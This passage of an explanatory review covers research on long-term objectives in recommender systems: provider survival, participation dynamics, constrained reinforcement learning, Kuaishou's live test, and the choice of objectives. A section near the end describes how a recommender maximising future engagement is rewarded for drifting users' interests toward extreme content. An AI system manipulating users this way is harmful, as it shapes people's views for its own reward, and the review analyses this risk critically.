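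With many providers, the switches make the problem hard to solve exactly, so the researchers let them take fractional values and then rounded the results. In simulations, they compared this method with an ordinary recommender that always picks the best match. When some topics were much more popular than others, the method raised the number of surviving providers from 34 to 42 and average user welfare from −5.68 to −3.40, on a scale where 0 is perfect. When topics were equally popular, it raised the number of survivors from 44 to 48. The method also did better in simulations with preferences learned from film ratings and Twitter follower lists.

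These results assume that the operator knows every provider's threshold and every user's tastes, that no new providers join, and that no one behaves strategically. The last assumption matters in practice, because a provider that knew the platform supports anyone about to leave would have a reason to exaggerate how much exposure it needs.

### When the platform can grow

Mladenov's providers can only stay or leave. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, let groups of viewers and creators grow as well as shrink. In each period, a group of size $\lambda_t$ moves part of the way towards the size that its current payoff can support:

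$$\lambda_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\lambda_t + \eta\,\bar\lambda(\text{payoff}_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the speed of adjustment. A creator group's payoff is its exposure, and a viewer group's payoff is its satisfaction. Satisfaction rises as creator groups grow, because a larger pool contains more good items.

Suppose one creator group always gives viewers a utility of 0.6, while another gives them 0.5 now but would give 0.8 at twice its size. A recommender that ranks by current relevance never shows the second group, so it never grows. Kiyohara and colleagues call the utility lost through having the wrong populations "population regret", and the utility lost by not ranking optimally for the current populations "policy regret". Ranking by current relevance eliminates policy regret but not population regret.

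They also show that ranking by relevance is good enough if growth improves every creator group's content at the same constant rate. In that case, adding random exposure lowers long-run welfare. The proof is exact for one group of viewers and gives bounds for several. Supporting weaker groups raises long-run welfare only if some groups would improve more than others, or if the gains from growth level off.

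Their alternative, the look-ahead policy, predicts the population sizes that today's exposure would lead to and chooses the exposure that would benefit viewers most at those sizes. In a simulation with 20 viewer groups and 20 creator groups, ranking by relevance lost creators and did worse in the long run than recommending at random. The look-ahead policy did better than both, even though random recommendation kept the most creators, so the number of surviving creators alone is a poor guide to what viewers get.

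A second simulation used KuaiRec, the short-video data that Brantley's team used to test its controllers. Ranking by relevance beat random recommendation and roughly matched the look-ahead policy on welfare, but a mixture with 60% weight on the look-ahead policy did best. The viewers' tastes came from real data, but the researchers invented the rules for how viewers and creators join and leave. Kiyohara says in an AIhub interview, *Policy design for two-sided platforms with participation dynamics* (2025), that the findings matter most for items with low quality now and room to grow, such as a new category of products. An operator would have to identify those items in advance.

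Users who leave also distort the data an operator might use to choose a target. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the larger group 50%. Anyone who gets none leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, whose probability of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users. The smaller group shrinks to a small fraction of the users. If an operator later asked the remaining users what they wanted, most of the answers would come from the larger group.

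### Learning from whole sequences

The methods so far need a model of how people react. Reinforcement learning instead learns from trial and error which actions lead to good results later. It treats recommendation as a Markov decision process, in which the system observes a state (such as what the user recently watched), takes an action (a list), receives a reward (such as a click) and moves to a new state that depends on the action. In the constrained version, the system looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that will

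$$\text{maximise } \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \ge \tau.$$

This looks like the long-term constraint from earlier, with two changes. The expectation now depends on the policy, so it accounts for how a ranking can change who comes back and what they want. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$ per video, a reward 14 videos ahead counts for about half as much as an immediate one. If the operator discounts progress as well, $\tau$ is no longer a plain total, and exposure late in the month helps less than exposure today.

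According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), most work on long-term fairness in recommenders uses such decision processes. An early example, *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021), limits the exposure of popular items, defined as the 20% with the most impressions so far. The group changes as the system runs. If the recommender meets this limit by favouring one obscure item, that item soon joins the popular group, and the other obscure items are no better off.

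Their system has an "actor", a neural network that picks items, and two "critics". One critic predicts future clicks and the other predicts how many popular items the user will see. With these predictions the actor can learn from each step without waiting for the sequence to end. The researchers trained it on film ratings from MovieLens with three different limits. Accuracy in the table is normalised DCG, which is 100 for a perfect list, and all results are for 20 recommendations:

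| Method | Popular films, smaller dataset | Accuracy | Popular films, larger dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recommender without a limit | 100% | 6.5 | 100% | 5.1 |
| Singh and Joachims's method | 91% | 4.4 | 99% | 4.0 |
| Ge's system, limit 100% | 86% | 9.3 | 92% | 6.4 |
| Ge's system, limit 80% | 66% | 7.1 | 71% | 5.1 |
| Ge's system, limit 40% | 37% | 2.9 | 61% | 3.5 |

A limit of 100% restricts nothing, so the high accuracy in that row comes from the learning method, not the constraint. Tightening the limit to 40% cut accuracy by more than two thirds on the smaller dataset. On the larger one, 61% of the films shown were still popular, far above the limit. A controller would have detected this gap and raised its boost.

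Ge and colleagues also ran a simulation of 400 steps, in which items changed groups according to how often the system had shown them. Their system kept the share of popular films well below the level under Singh and Joachims's method, though the share fluctuated more. The comparison favoured their system somewhat, because the older method updated its group labels only once every 100 steps and could re-rank only candidates that an ordinary recommender had picked.

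An operator may hesitate to hand its whole ranking to a learner of this kind. *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that minimises expected long-term harm plus a penalty for departing from the existing ranker's rankings. The optimal policy draws from those rankings, giving more weight to the ones that lead to less harm. In tests with Reddit data, this reduced misinformation and incivility in the rankings without changing them much. The harm has to be something the operator can count, such as misinformation near the top of the list. Tabibian and colleagues admit that this is only a proxy for welfare, and that the quality of the proxy limits their method.

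### A live test at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has tried constrained reinforcement learning on real users. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) maximise watch time while trying to preserve other responses, such as shares and comments. In principle, each of these has a minimum level, but tuning a multiplier for each minimum would take too long because each trial requires retraining the system.

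They use two stages instead. The first trains a separate policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ that only maximises interactions. The second trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to the first. With one secondary goal, the ideal main policy picks video $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the extra watch time to be expected from choosing this video. A large $\lambda$ keeps the system near the interaction policy, and a small one lets it chase watch time. Tabibian's solution has the same form, with the existing ranker in place of $\pi_{\text{int}}$ and avoided harm in place of watch time.

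In the live test, the company compared three methods with its standard ranker:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues regard changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant on this platform. By that standard, the two-stage method increased watch time, shares and downloads without clearly reducing comments. Kuaishou fully launched the method.

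This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can balance several goals in production, but the goals were not long-term. Each learning sequence began when a user opened the app and ended when the user left. The company trained the models for a couple of days and measured the results within one day. The method also guarantees only that the learned policy stays close to another policy, not that any metric reaches a given level, so an operator couldn't use it to promise a 3% rise in shares.

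It is hard to judge how far other companies have gone. De Pasquale and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning for recommenders promising but "largely experimental". Kuaishou's launch is an exception, and YouTube's Learned Ranking Function also predicts rewards beyond the next click. Rastogi and colleagues cite another Kuaishou project, a 2023 one on user retention, that uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights on clicks, shares and likes.

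### Rare rewards and changeable users

The Kuaishou work also shows that rare feedback can have little influence on what a recommender learns, even within a single session. In the public dataset that Cai's team used for offline tests, users clicked on 38% of videos, liked 1.6% and marked 0.05% as hated. A single critic trained on the combined reward learned mostly from the frequent signals, and the resulting policy scored 28% worse on hated videos than a copy of the logged recommender. A policy trained with a separate critic for each signal scored 8% better than that copy.

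Signals such as monthly subscription renewals are far rarer still. A subscriber who sees ten lists a day has seen about 300 by the time of renewal, and the system gets a single yes or no. That answer doesn't show which lists mattered, or whether any did, since the person may have changed jobs. Rastogi and colleagues say that this credit-assignment problem, sparse feedback and the enormous number of possible states prevent operators from simply applying reinforcement learning to such goals.

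Another objection is that, even if the learning works, a system that optimises over months can increase its reward by changing its users. In De Pasquale's model of opinions, a user's interest in a topic is a number between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a little towards the content shown. Engagement with the strongest content, which has a value of 1, equals the user's interest. If each video closes a tenth of the gap between the user's interest and the content, a user who starts at 0.6 and sees only the strongest content reaches 0.86 after ten videos, and engagement with that content rises equally. An ordinary recommender may cause this drift by accident, but one that maximises future engagement is directly rewarded for causing it.

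An exposure floor for other viewpoints would slow the drift but leave the incentive in place. Replacing engagement with return rates doesn't remove the incentive either, because people also return out of habit. Rastogi and colleagues mention manipulation of users as a known danger but don't test for it.

### Learning in layers

Rastogi and colleagues use clicks to learn a small family of sensible ranking policies, then use slower feedback only to choose among them. This avoids having to learn the whole ranking from slow feedback. They describe two ways to build the family. The operator can train one ranker and create variants by boosting different groups of items, or it can train a single ranker that takes the weights on clicks, likes and purchases as an input, so that each set of weights gives a different policy.

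To learn which variant suits which user, the system first assigns variants at random and records who comes back. It then looks for a selection policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

where $x_i$ describes user $i$, $a_i$ is the variant that user got, $p_i$ is the probability with which the system picked it, and $r_i$ is the long-term reward. If the system chose among four variants with equal probability, and the new policy would always give this kind of user the second one, then such users who got the second variant count four times and the others not at all. In this way the operator can estimate how a policy would have done without running it.

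Their recommender experiment used KuaiRand, the same public dataset as Cai's offline tests, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. A neural network learned to predict which videos users would click. The upper layer then chose which group of videos to boost for each user. The researchers gave each group of users a hidden preference for one group of videos. This preference didn't affect clicks but did affect how soon the user returned. The system earned a reward of 1/2 when a simulated user came back after two days.

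With between two and five groups, the layered method kept the return rate high but lost some clicks. It beat ranking by clicks alone, random boosts, and the same boost for everyone, and it still worked despite moderate errors in the click predictions. The method can therefore find a preference that clicks don't reveal, but the researchers had built that preference into the experiment. The experiment can't show whether real users have such preferences, or whether a boost would bring them back.

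The 98% saving in long-term data mentioned earlier comes from a constructed numerical example, not from this experiment. The example assumes that the system has already learned 49 of 50 parameters from clicks, which leaves only 2% to learn from long-term data, so the assumption largely determines the result. If short-term data is also counted, at a tenth of the weight because it arrives ten times as often, the saving is 88%. The saving would shrink quickly if the system had learned the wrong values for many parameters from clicks, which is the problem that long-term feedback is meant to correct.

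In a more direct comparison, on a toy problem with ten items and two kinds of user, a standard reinforcement learning method needed 10 to 62 times as many long-term observations as the layered method to reach the same reward. The layered method only had to choose among eight boost sizes.

An exposure target could replace the boost. Each policy in the family would then be a controller with a different target, say 5%, 10% or 15% for small suppliers, and the upper layer would learn which target works best. Rastogi and colleagues say that methods such as Brantley's can serve as one level of their framework in this way.

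The operator can assign targets to users at random when the goal concerns users. This fails, as A/B tests do, when the goal concerns suppliers, because all users share the same suppliers. The operator would then have to vary the target between separate markets, such as cities in a delivery service. With 20 cities and one measurement per quarter, it would collect 80 observations a year, enough to compare two or three targets but not to fit a detailed policy.

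### Who decides which outcome counts

All of these methods require someone to define a good outcome first. Kuaishou used watch time, which it values because it correlates with the number of daily users. Kiyohara and colleagues add up satisfaction over everyone on the platform, so gaining a million mildly satisfied users can count as an improvement even if existing users are slightly worse off. Mladenov and colleagues count only benefits to users, and support a provider only if users benefit. They acknowledge that any measure of fairness reflects the values behind the system's design.

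The choice of objective can reverse the decision. In another of Mladenov's examples, moving one user to a less suitable provider keeps that provider on the platform for nine others. With the same small quantity set to 0.1, the nine gain 0.1 each and the one loses 0.8. The move raises total utility by 0.1, but a rule that protects whoever loses most forbids it. The researchers let the operator add a penalty on the largest individual loss, but the operator must choose its weight. In the three-creator example, by contrast, letting creator 2 go gives higher total utility if this creator needs 15%, but the floor is better for the worst-off group.

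Return rates can also be a poor target because, as Rastogi and colleagues point out, some people would rather use a platform less. In a simulated chatbot that recommends food, they add a third layer for these people. The layer keeps raising the weekly return rate for one group of users, and for another it stops raising the rate at a threshold. But the researchers wrote the users' preferences into the simulation. On a real platform, the operator would have to ask people whether they want to use it less, or infer this from their behaviour, and its revenue gives it little reason to do either.

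Regulators could choose the outcome instead, as the US government did for housing adverts. But to set a level of exposure that keeps small creators in business, they would need to know how creators respond to different levels, and the best evidence would come from experiments that only the operator can run.
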